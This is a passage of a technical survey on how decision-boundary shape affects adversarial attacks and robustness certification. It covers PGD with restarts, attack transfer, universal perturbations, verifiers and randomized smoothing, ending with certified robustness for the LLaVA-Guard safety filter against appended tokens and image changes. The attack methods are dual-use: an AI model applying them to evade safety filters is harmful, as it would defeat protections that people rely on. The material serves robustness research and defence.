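Their defence moves each image's vector in such a direction. For one version of CLIP, it gave an average accuracy of 82.9% on attacked images but only 56.7% on clean ones. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the best possible attack cannot exceed clean accuracy. The 82.9% figure therefore greatly overstates the defence's robustness. One likely reason is that the attack uses the correct label to decide how to change the image, so undoing the change reveals the label.

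For models that fuse sound and video, the closest measurement is the 2022 study's convexity score, which uses each encoder's features before fusion. One obstacle is the computation needed to apply the image-classifier methods to larger models. Even for WideResNet, Paiton and colleagues reduced the curvature analysis to ten images and eight directions. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many input values as a CIFAR-10 image, so its full matrix of second derivatives has about 2,400 times as many entries, or 23 billion. Comparing gradients at nearby points avoids storing this matrix but gives the curvature in only one direction at a time.

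## How boundary shape affects the search for attacks and their transfer

An attacker needs only one point on the far side of a decision boundary, whereas measuring the boundary takes many points on it. Attackers usually search locally, starting near the image and following the slope of the loss uphill. If the loss has several peaks, the search can stop at one where the model's answer is still correct. Such failures seldom protect ordinary image classifiers, because adversarial directions fill large subspaces around most images. Whether an attack also works on a second model depends mainly on how close the two models' boundaries are.

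### Climbing the loss

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) define the attacker's problem as finding the change δ to an input x, with ‖δ‖ within the budget ε, that maximises the loss L(x + δ, y), where y is the correct answer. The loss is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability, so a high enough loss means a wrong answer.

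The standard method is projected gradient ascent, which the literature usually calls projected gradient descent, or PGD. The 2022 audio-visual study used it with an ℓ₂ budget. In the ℓ∞ norm, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π clips every number to within ε of its original value. Suppose two pixels have the values 0.60 and 0.80, ε is 0.10 and α is 0.04, and the loss rises with the first pixel and falls with the second. After two steps the pixels are at 0.68 and 0.72. A third step would take them to 0.72 and 0.68, and clipping returns both to 0.70. In a multimodal model, the attacker clips each modality to its own budget.

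The fast gradient sign method takes only one such step, which can fail where the boundary bends. Suppose a fusion rule scores an input by the larger of its audio number a and video number v, and answers "yes" if that score exceeds 1. At (2, 1.5), the score depends only on a, so an attacker who may lower each number by up to 1.2 and takes a single step lowers only a, to 0.8. The answer stays "yes" because v is still 1.5. With steps of 0.1, the attacker lowers a until it drops below v, then alternates between them until neither exceeds 1. Here the non-convexity of the "yes" region only means that the attacker needs more steps. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a strong attack may need thousands of steps to estimate robustness accurately.

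### Why one run proves little

More steps do not help a search that is climbing toward a local maximum of the loss where the model still answers correctly. Suppose the attacker can change a single number by at most 1 in either direction, and the model answers correctly when the change is between −0.9 and 1.2. The loss is lowest at −0.4 and rises on both sides. A search that starts below −0.4 ends at −1, where the answer is wrong, but one that starts above −0.4 ends at 1, where the answer is still correct. If the attacker picks the starting point at random between −1 and 1, the search succeeds 30% of the time.

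With eight independent starts, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. If only 1% of starting points led to a wrong answer, the attacker would need about 300 starts for a 95% chance. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that no adversarial example exists. The correct region in this example is an interval, so a loss can have several peaks even when the region around the input is convex.

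Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, found that more restarts can make an attack much stronger. Their defence for CLIP leaves both encoders unchanged and trains small networks that adjust the captions to each image and pass information from the captions to the image encoder. When they attacked it with 100 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, increasing the restarts from one to eight reduced accuracy from 85.2% to 54.9% on OxfordPets, a set of cat and dog photographs, and from 57.6% to 37.8% on DTD, a set of textures.

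If all images were equally likely to survive a start, and the starts were independent, eight starts would have left accuracies of only 28% and 1%. Some images must be much harder to attack than others. The effect of the restarts may also reflect more than the number of peaks, because the defence combines its answers for 32 randomly altered copies of the image, and each restart gives it another chance to make a random mistake. Even with eight restarts, the defence did better than the best rival methods did with one (41.0% and 32.7%).

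Other networks lose much less accuracy when the attacker restarts. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The loss peaks it found were about as far apart as random points in the ball, which at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 means an ℓ₂ distance of about 1.4. But the losses at these peaks were nearly equal, in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. When the peaks are this similar, more restarts reveal little more than the first run.

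Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack that relies only on gradients will find much higher peaks than PGD does, though they acknowledge that isolated higher peaks may exist. If only one starting point in a million leads to such a peak, 100,000 random starts would miss it about 90% of the time.

*MemLoss* (2025) also found that more attack steps or restarts barely lowered the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three restarts made attacks on vision transformers and CLIP models more successful, but the order of the models by vulnerability generally stayed the same. Using too few restarts may therefore distort a model's measured robust accuracy more than its rank among other models.

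In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) conclude that there are many local optima, because their gradient-free local search ended at many different perturbations when run with 1,000 random seeds per image. The search raises randomly chosen pixel values until the model's answer changes, then lowers each one as far as it can without restoring the correct answer.

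The same search would also end at different points on a flat boundary. If the answer changes when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, one run from (0, 0) may stop near (1, 0) and another near (0.5, 0.5), but only the second is close to the smallest change that works. Their tests of seven global search methods are better evidence about the value of gradients. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, all seven failed on nearly every CIFAR-10 image, while at 0.1 most of them changed the majority of answers.

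### Why local search usually succeeds

An attacker can succeed without finding the best direction. If a flat boundary is at distance r and the ℓ₂ budget is ε, the attacker can reach it along any direction whose cosine with the shortest path is at least r/ε. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, prove that the largest number of mutually perpendicular directions with a cosine of at least α to a given direction is 1/α², rounded down, or the number of dimensions if that is smaller. There cannot be more, because the squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1.

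With α = r/ε, where r is the image's distance from a flat boundary and ε is the attack budget, there are (ε/r)² perpendicular adversarial directions. For example, an image at distance 0.1 has 25 of them within the standard budget of 0.5. Any mixture of these directions with positive weights is also adversarial when scaled to length ε, because positive weights that produce a unit vector add up to at least 1. Adversarial examples therefore fill a solid cone around the shortest path to the boundary.

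Tramèr and colleagues looked for such directions in two fully connected MNIST networks, with an ℓ₂ budget of 5, or 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly. They found 44 per image on average in the first network, and 25 of these also fooled the second. Random perturbations from the space spanned by these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. In a pair of convolutional networks, they found 15 directions, and only two transferred. Paiton and colleagues later found dozens of adversarial directions around CIFAR-10 photographs as well.

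Because these subspaces are large, an attacker can succeed while searching only a small part of the input space. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) restricted PGD to m randomly chosen dimensions out of d. On an ImageNet network, the success rate dropped significantly only when m was below about 10% of d. For a given network and norm, the success rate depended almost entirely on ε·√(m/d) for ℓ₂ budgets and on ε·m/d for ℓ∞ budgets.

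A linear score produces the same rule. An ℓ∞ attack can change the score by at most its budget times the sum of the absolute weights, and a random half of the inputs has about half of that sum. For ℓ₂ budgets, the rule matches Fawzi and colleagues' formula for random slices. An attacker who controls a random half of the inputs therefore needs twice the ℓ∞ budget, or 1.41 times the ℓ₂ budget, of an attacker who controls them all. Godfrey and colleagues suggest using the rule to estimate the risk when an attacker can reach only some of a model's modalities. But they chose the dimensions at random, and a modality is not a random sample of the inputs. In the 2022 audio-visual study, for example, attacking the video in Kinetics-Sounds did far more damage than attacking the audio.

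In *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023) work out how large a subspace an attacker must search. The answer depends on α, the share of the gradient's length that lies in the subspace. For a random subspace with k of the d dimensions, α is again about √(k/d). In their example, the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, a flat boundary through the origin separates two classes, and the attacker searches a random subspace of √d dimensions. A change of length d^(1/4) then moves about 68% of one class across the boundary. For d = 3,072, the subspace has 55 dimensions and the change has length 7.4, compared with 55 for a typical input.

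Their theorem for bent boundaries assumes that the gradient has a length of at least β at the input and changes by at most θ within the attacker's reach. The guaranteed success rate is then the same as for a flat boundary with α reduced to α − θ/β. If the gradient changes by up to 10% of β, α falls from 1 to 0.9 for an attacker who searches all dimensions. In a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, α starts at only 0.1, so the same change reduces it to zero and removes the guarantee, though the attack may still work.

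In practice, such searches often succeed. Dohmatob and colleagues cite an earlier attack, SimBA, that succeeded on more than 98.6% of ImageNet images by changing as few as 1,665 of about 150,000 input numbers. Their theory covers only classifiers with two classes. Their proof that neural networks meet its conditions covers only networks with random weights and two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their starting values during training. In their experiments, which included fully trained networks, the success rates were always at least as high as the theory predicted.

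### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a model on most images. It can exist if the shortest paths to the boundary point in similar directions for different images. Dohmatob and colleagues measure this by finding the few dimensions that contain most of the squared length of many images' gradient directions. If these dimensions contain 90% of the squared length on average, then at least about 87% of the images have half or more of their gradient's length in them. In networks that distinguish handwritten 0s from 8s, one dimension stood out, and moving along it changed the classification of many digits.

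With two classes and a flat boundary, however, a perturbation that moves one class towards the boundary pushes the other away from it, so it can fool the model on only half of the images if the classes are equally common. A curved boundary has no such limit. Suppose that along a direction v, parallel to the nearest part of the boundary, the boundary curves around an image in a circle of radius 10r, where r is the image's distance from the boundary. A path from the image along v would never meet a flat boundary, but it crosses this one after √(2 × 10 − 1)·r ≈ 4.4r in either direction, as with the large sphere described earlier. If the boundary curves this way along v for every image, the same perturbation works on all of them.

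In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this explanation on a small CIFAR-10 network. They used 100 training images to find the directions in which the boundary around an image curved most strongly on average. Random combinations of these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, with perturbations a fifth as long as random noise needs. An earlier algorithm had a similar success rate but needed at least 2,000 images. Random combinations of the shortest attack directions, which should work better under the flat explanation, worked less well.

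These combinations were nearly perpendicular, so a network can learn to resist some and remain vulnerable to the rest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use this to explain why retraining on universal perturbations had helped little. The strongly curved directions also overlapped between networks with different architectures, which may be why universal perturbations often transfer. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) studies universal perturbations for CLIP encoders and how they affect vision-language models built on those encoders.

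### Transfer between models

An attacker without access to a model's weights can build an attack on another model and hope that it transfers. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, begin with two models that compute the same function in different ways. The first turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) with H numbers and computes the score w·φ(x). The second uses the vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel out:

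(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x).

The two models give the same score as each other on every input, so their decision boundaries in input space are identical, however irregular. Any input-space attack on one therefore works equally well on the other. Stevinson and colleagues' result for rotated feature layouts is an example.

Separately trained models have different boundaries, but these can be close together. Tramèr and colleagues measured how far they had to move MNIST digits in the attack direction to cross each model's boundary. The average distance was 1.64 for the network used to build the attack, and the second network's boundary was on average 0.32 from the first. With an adversarially trained second network, this gap grew to 0.63. Even then, a change of about 2.3 would typically cross both boundaries, and the attacks had a length of 5. An attacker can therefore make transfer more likely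 by going well past the first boundary.

Adversarial examples can fail to transfer even between vulnerable models. Tramèr and colleagues constructed a variant of MNIST on which they did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that plain PGD attacks transferred well among adversarially trained classifiers, even across architectures, but only weakly between other pairs. The adversarially trained classifiers were also sensitive to changes in similar parts of the input, while the other pairs had almost no such overlap.

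*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks built on adversarially trained networks generally transferred better to other models. It argues that these networks rely on features of whole objects, which many models use. Adversarial training can therefore protect a model against direct attacks while making it a better tool for attacking others. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer between detectors also depended on whether they shared an architecture, pretraining or training data, and that the importance of each factor varied with the type of attack.

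### Perturbations of internal representations

Gupta and colleagues' two models are no longer equivalent if the attacker changes the internal vector instead of the input. Adding δ to this vector changes the first model's score by w·δ and the second's by (Qᵀw)·δ. These changes are equal for every δ only if w = Qᵀw. Suppose the first model's score is the first number in its internal vector, and the second model stores the same numbers in reverse order, so its score is the last number. Adding 0.5 to the first number in each vector raises the first model's score by 0.5 and leaves the second's unchanged.

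To find the typical effect, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation or reflection and use the perturbation that works best on the first model. The ratio R of its effect on the second model to its effect on the first is then the cosine of the angle between w and Qw, which behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector in H dimensions. It averages zero, so the perturbation is as likely to help the second model as to harm it. Its average absolute value is about

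√(2/(πH)),

or 0.012 for H = 4,096. The paper describes the harm as falling exponentially with H, but that is true only of the chance of a large R. For H = 4,096, the probability that |R| exceeds 0.1 is below three in a billion, while its typical size falls only as 1/√H.

Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. They looked for a single perturbation that would make a network assign 20 images of one class to another chosen class. When they added it to the images, it worked on other networks about as often as on the ones used to find it, or slightly less often. When they added it to the vectors at an inner layer, it worked on the original networks but rarely on others. Perturbations at the first layer did sometimes transfer, possibly because the networks' vectors were still similar there. Neither a larger budget nor more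 source networks improved transfer.

The ℓ∞ budgets in this experiment ranged from 0.25 to 1. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest is about eight times the standard budget, and the largest would let the attacker replace an image completely. The high transfer rate in input space may therefore not hold for small perturbations.

The results for language models also fit the theory. Perturbations of internal vectors rarely transferred between independently developed models, whose vectors had an average cosine similarity below 0.05. They transferred consistently between fine-tuned versions of one model, where the similarity was above 0.9.

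Gupta and colleagues built text attacks on two vision-language models at a time and tested them on 14 others. They report success rates between 0% and 100%, with some sign that attacks transferred better between models that shared a language model. In earlier studies, adversarial images had transferred between such models little or not at all. Gupta and colleagues suggest that images act like perturbations of internal vectors, because each model has its own projector, which converts image features into vectors for the language model.

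But an image is an input, and by their proof, models computing the same function share every input-space attack. Since the image attacks did not transfer, these models must respond differently to the altered images, and the proof does not explain why. Perturbations of the vectors just after the projector did transfer, although the similarity measurements found no pair of models with similar vectors there. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measures are heuristic and that they did not study models that fuse images and text from the start.

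### Which features of the boundary hinder an attacker

Non-convexity alone does not hinder an attacker. In the example of the disc with answer A and the surrounding ring with answer B, region B is non-convex, but local search still reaches the disc from every starting point if the loss for an input in B rises steadily towards the centre. The shape of the wrong answer's region matters more. Whatever the shape of the correct region, local search is certain to succeed if the wrong answer's lead over the correct one has a single peak within the budget and is positive there. Splitting a wrong answer's region into several pieces can help the attacker, because reaching any piece within the budget is enough.

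Only the distance to the boundary can rule out every attack, because no search can succeed if the nearest boundary lies beyond the perturbation budget. A boundary within the budget is still hard to find if the search reaches it from only a few starting points, or if the gradient changes direction so quickly that it is a poor guide to the next step. Gradients can also point in the wrong direction even when the boundary is close and smooth, a problem called gradient masking. These obstacles make an attack harder but not impossible, and an attacker may avoid them by building the attack on another model.

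Attacks are harder to transfer between models whose boundaries bend differently. An attack that relies on a bend in one model's boundary can fail on another model, even if both boundaries are equally close to the image. This difference protects a defender little if the attacker can use the defended model's gradients.

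## How boundary shape limits certification

A certificate is a proof that the model gives the same answer to every input within a stated distance of a given one, called the certified radius. Unlike a failed attack, it rules out better attacks within that distance. Geometrically, a certificate fits a ball around the input inside the decision region. The ball's radius cannot exceed the distance to the nearest boundary, even if the region extends much farther in every other direction. For example, the region between two parallel planes 0.2 apart is unbounded, but no ball inside it can have a radius above 0.1. Most methods certify a smaller ball than the largest that fits, because they replace the bent region with a simpler shape.

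### Exact verification

An exact verifier either proves that the answer cannot change within the budget or finds an input where it does. A ReLU network is linear for any fixed on-off pattern of its units, so the verifier can take each pattern in turn and use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to determine whether a wrong answer is possible. Units that stay on or stay off throughout the ball add no cases. Each of the others can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided units give up to about a billion.

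This problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but no known algorithm can efficiently find one, or rule one out, in every case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark that shows where the difficulty comes from. It turns instances of 3-SAT, another NP-complete problem, into ReLU networks. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃".

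If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, relu(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) equals 1 when the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" is false and 0 otherwise. The network also has to rule out values between 0 and 1. It does this with the term relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) for each variable, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input can make all these terms zero only if the formula has a solution. The inputs that the verifier has to find are therefore isolated corners of a cube, and a 100-dimensional cube has about 10³⁰ corners.

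Four tools nonetheless solved all 100 benchmark instances, which had up to 100 variables. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier.

### Convex relaxation

Verifiers avoid most of the cases by replacing each undecided ReLU with a simpler, convex set of possible outputs. Suppose a unit's input z can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The true graph of relu(z) has a corner at 0. The relaxation replaces it with the triangle

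relu(z) ≥ 0, relu(z) ≥ z, relu(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2.

At z = 0, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.5. If the input ranges from −2 to 2, the error at 0 can reach 1. A larger budget therefore loosens the relaxation as well as leaving more units undecided.

These errors can prevent a proof even when the classifier's answer never changes. The folding function from earlier, T(x) = 2relu(x) − 4relu(x − 0.5), never exceeds 1, so a classifier that answers A whenever T(x) is below 1.2 gives the same answer for every x between −1 and 1. At x = 0.5, however, the triangle allows the first unit to output 0.75 instead of 0.5, while the second can still output 0. The upper bound on T is then 1.5, which exceeds 1.2, so it cannot prove that the answer is always A.

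Geometrically, a ball of inputs usually produces a non-convex set of outputs at a given layer, and the relaxation encloses that set in a convex one. In the two-unit network that computes |x|, the inputs from −2 to 2 map to an L-shaped curve. Any convex set that contains the L also contains the point (1, 1), which no input produces. If the network's answer at such a point is wrong, the verifier raises a false alarm.

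Splitting the problem can remove the error. In the example with T, the first unit is always off when x is below 0 and always on when x is above 0, so the relaxation is exact for that unit on each side. The upper limits are then 0 and 1, which proves that the answer is always A. Branch and bound repeatedly computes relaxed bounds, accepts the parts of the problem that they settle, and splits the rest.

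### What verifiers could prove in 2026

α,β-CROWN, which combines relaxations with branch and bound, won the July 2026 competition. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives some idea of how far relaxation alone can go. It searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, then tries to prove the property with relaxed bounds, without splitting. It produced 544 proofs. The table compares the two tools on five benchmarks. Some of the properties in these benchmarks are false, so no tool can prove them.

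| Benchmark | Properties | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 150 | 120 | 121 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classification | 1,080 | 161 | 418 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 200 | 0 | 127 |
| Networks trained for certification | 60 | 0 | 27 |

The totals exaggerate the difference. SuperSimple took part in fewer benchmarks, and the makers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark had removed the images that a basic relaxation could certify. The malware results also show that relaxation is sometimes enough. But where relaxation fails, splitting can still prove many cases.

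The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which covered changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers were much smaller, with about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers. Their makers had also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training. Encoders like CLIP's are far larger and keep the layers that are hard to relax. The competition included one multimodal network with 50 properties, but the organisers have not yet published a description of it.

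When a verifier runs out of time on an image, it remains unknown whether the network is robust on that image. Ladner and colleagues report tests of two CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% of the images for the narrower network and timed out on 6.6%. For the wider network, it certified 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%. The true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6% for the narrower network and from 60.3% to 74.6% for the wider one, so the tests do not show which network is more robust.

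For inputs extremely close to a boundary, rounding can make the answer depend on the order in which a program does its arithmetic. The competition organisers ran every proposed counterexample in one fixed software environment and put those that met the output conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate category. Even the winning tool gave one incorrect result in the main track.

### Lipschitz bounds

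Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius without any search. The constant must be a proved upper bound, because an estimate from sampled inputs does not guarantee the radius. For classifiers with many possible answers, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, uses the difference between the two highest scores as the margin. If K is a Lipschitz constant for the whole list of scores in the ℓ₂ norm, the difference between any two scores can change by at most √2·K per unit of distance, so a margin of m gives a certified radius of m/(√2·K).

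The usual way to bound K is to multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants, but the product can be far larger than K. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their combined constant is 1, but the product of their separate constants is 4. Ten such pairs give a bound of about a million, which makes the certified radius about a million times smaller than the true constant would allow.

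*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this problem by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Every layer then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and so does the whole network. The non-linear step takes the absolute value of some of the vector's entries, which folds the space without stretching it.

Such a network can still have non-convex regions, because folding alone can produce them. But fine folds keep certified radii small. If the difference between two scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1, two inputs with opposite answers and margins of m must be at least 2m apart. The gentle folding network described earlier has 1,024 boundary points between 0 and 1, so neighbouring points are about 0.001 apart. No input between two of them can have a certified radius above about 0.0005.

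The largest LipNeXt network has 2 billion parameters. On ImageNet, it classified 41.0% of images correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of images classified correctly with a certified ℓ₂ radius of 1, was 22.4%. The best earlier Lipschitz-based network in the comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2%. Hu and colleagues trained a separate version for a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14), which had an accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2%. In smaller tests with 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, so the method still benefits from scale.

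These radii are small for large images. An ℓ₂ change of length 1, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, alters each value by only about 0.66/255. LipNeXt also excludes attention, whose Lipschitz constant is hard to control, and instead moves information between parts of the image by shifting some features one position horizontally or vertically. For CLIP, the main obstacle is the lack of a good bound on the encoder's Lipschitz constant. The distance from an image vector to the flat boundary between two captions is known exactly. For a distance of 0.045, a proven constant of 0.1 would give a certified radius of 0.45 in pixel space.

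### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with almost any model because it needs only the model's answers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input number, runs the model on many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, not to the original model.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of image x gets the most common answer. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, set out how far p can fall when an attacker moves x by a vector δ of length r. The move makes some noisy images more likely and others less likely. For a noisy image z, the ratio of its new probability density to its old one is

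γ(z) = exp((δ·(z − x) − r²/2)/σ²).

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst decision region for the defender contains the points with the lowest ratios, because they lose the most probability. The ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, so the worst region is a half-space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

The rest is a one-dimensional calculation. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For the half-space to have probability p, its boundary must be σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x. After the attacker moves the image by r, the distance is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) − r, and the probability is

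Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This stays above one half as long as r is less than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. The formula is also a Lipschitz certificate, because it limits the change in Φ⁻¹(p) to at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

The program estimates p from a finite number of noisy copies, so it uses a statistical lower bound that is wrong with a small probability α. If all n copies get the same answer, the bound is α^(1/n). With α = 0.01, the largest possible radius is 1.7σ for 100 copies, 3.3σ for 10,000 and 3.9σ for 100,000. According to early analyses, each image needs 10,000 to 100,000 copies, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Seferis and colleagues conclude that 100 to 1,000 times fewer can be enough, with little loss. The limit on the radius matters mainly for images with p very close to 1.

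### What smoothing does to a bent boundary

If the original boundary is flat, smoothing leaves it in place and the radius R equals the true distance, but smoothing moves a bent boundary. The two-unit network answers A when |x| exceeds 1 and B otherwise. With σ = 0.5, the boundaries stay almost exactly at −1 and 1. With σ = 1.5, the network answers A for 50.5% of the noisy copies of even the input 0, so smoothing changes every B answer to A, which removes the non-convexity.

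In many dimensions, smoothing can shrink a region that curves around an image, even when the region is convex. Suppose the region is a ball of radius 10 in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate increases an input's squared distance from the centre by about 3,072σ², so the smoothed region is a ball of radius about √(100 − 3,072σ²). When σ = 0.1, the radius is about 8.3. When σ = 0.2, the expression under the root is negative, and the smoothed region vanishes.

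The certificate for an image at the centre is much smaller still. With σ = 0.1 and 10,000 noisy copies, every copy stays inside the original ball, but the largest radius that the sample can certify is 0.33. More noise raises that limit until copies begin to fall outside the ball. The largest certified radius is about 0.57, at σ of about 0.17, although the original boundary is 10 away in every direction. The formula uses only p, so it must allow for the worst region with that probability, which is a half-space.

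Smoothing is more useful when the irregularities are small pockets of wrong answers. Random noise almost never hits a tiny pocket, so the pocket has almost no effect on the vote. But if the answer alternates many times within the range of the noise, as in the sawtooth network, each answer gets about half of the votes and smoothing can't give a useful certificate.

### How the guarantee depends on dimension

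A certified ℓ₂ radius guarantees little per pixel in a large image. If every value changes by at most e, the ℓ₂ length of the change is at most e·√d, where d is the number of values. A certified radius R therefore covers all changes of up to R/√d per value. For R = 1.16 and a 224 × 224 colour image, this limit is 0.0030, or 0.76/255, which is less than one step of an 8-bit image and about a tenth of the 8/255 used in the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark.

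Gaussian smoothing cannot guarantee an ℓ∞ radius larger than R/√d from p alone, because the boundary of the worst half-space is exactly that far away in the ℓ∞ norm when its weights are equal on all input values. To certify 8/255 at this resolution with p = 0.99, σ would have to be about 5.2, or five times the full brightness range, and that much noise would hide almost all of the photograph.

Using another kind of noise does not solve the problem if the noise is independent across pixels. In a linear classifier with equal weights, an attacker's small changes add up, while random ones mostly cancel out. To hide a change of e in each of the d input values, the noise therefore needs a standard deviation of at least about e·√d.

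Higher resolution can offset some of this loss. If each pixel becomes a block of k × k identical pixels, as in the enlarged MNIST digits, the classifier can average each block and tolerate k times as much noise, so the guarantee per pixel stays the same. Photographs usually gain new detail at higher resolution, and averaging would discard some of it.

### Why separate certificates for image and text do not combine

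As the rule "yes if a·v exceeds 1" showed, an input can keep its label when either modality is changed but lose it when both changes are made, so separate certificates cannot rule out a joint attack. Delattre and colleagues show how this affects randomized smoothing. Their attacker appends up to d tokens to a prompt and changes the image by an ℓ₂ distance of up to ε. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replaces some tokens in the part of the prompt the attacker can write. For a noisy text z₁ and a noisy image z₂, the attack multiplies the probability of the pair by γ₁(z₁)·γ₂(z₂). The worst region contains the pairs with the lowest products, so its image boundary lies at a different distance for each noisy text.

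Suppose, for example, that noise turns the clean prompt into text a two-thirds of the time and text b one-third of the time. The attack reverses these probabilities, so γ₁ is 0.5 for a and 2 for b. The correct answer has a probability of 88% before the attack, and the attacker can move the image by a distance of σ.

| Attack | Lowest possible probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Text only | 76% |
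| Image only | 57% |
| Both | 48% |

Each separate certificate keeps the correct answer above one half, but the joint attack can push it below. In the worst joint region, the boundary is 1.90σ from the image for text a and only 0.52σ for text b. No single image cutoff, combined with a separate rule for the text, describes this region. (The paper's own two-text example gives ratios of 1 and a large number M. These cannot both occur, because the ratios must average 1 under the clean distribution, but the argument holds for possible values such as 0.5 and 2.)

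The joint certificate finds the worst region by solving one equation for a threshold t:

Σ p₁(z₁)·Φ(r/(2σ) + (σ/r)·ln(t/γ₁(z₁))) = p,

where the sum runs over all noisy texts, p₁ is their probability for the clean prompt, and r is the length of the image change. The left side rises continuously with t, so there is exactly one solution. To get the probability after the attack, the method replaces p₁ with the attacked prompt's probabilities and subtracts r/σ inside Φ. It then takes the lowest result over all allowed changes to the text. With random replacement, this result depends only on how many tokens the attacker controls, so the program does not have to try every possible suffix.

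With text alone, the equation may have no exact solution, because the total probability rises in jumps. In the example, accepting only text a gives 67% and accepting both texts gives 100%, so reaching 88% requires accepting b in 64% of cases. The Gaussian noise in the image smooths out these jumps.

### Results for a text-image safety filter

Delattre and colleagues applied the method to LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model that labels content as safe or unsafe. They collected 400 internet memes in which the image and the text were each safe alone but unsafe together. They aimed to certify that the filter would still flag a meme despite changes to both the image and the text.

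The main comparison used 100 examples on which at least one of the compared methods could certify something, so its averages exclude the memes on which certification failed completely. The joint method gave an average image radius of 3.76 when the attacker could also add one token, compared with 3.99 for an image-only certificate. It certified 3.07 added tokens on average, compared with 3.26 for a text-only certificate.

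Certified accuracy falls quickly as the budget grows. For an image change of 0.5 and three added tokens, it was 38% with σ = 0.5 and 36% with σ = 1. With five or more added tokens, it was close to zero. The next table shows how the results at σ = 1 depend on β, the probability of replacing each suffix token.

| β | Share of examples certified | Average largest number of tokens | Average image radius at that number |
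|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 2.29 | 4.99 |
| 0.25 | 71% | 3.07 | 3.21 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 4.00 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 41% | 8.00 | 4.57 |

When the procedure replaces more tokens, the attacker has less influence, but it certifies fewer examples. At β = 1, the procedure replaces every token in the suffix, so what the attacker writes there hardly matters.

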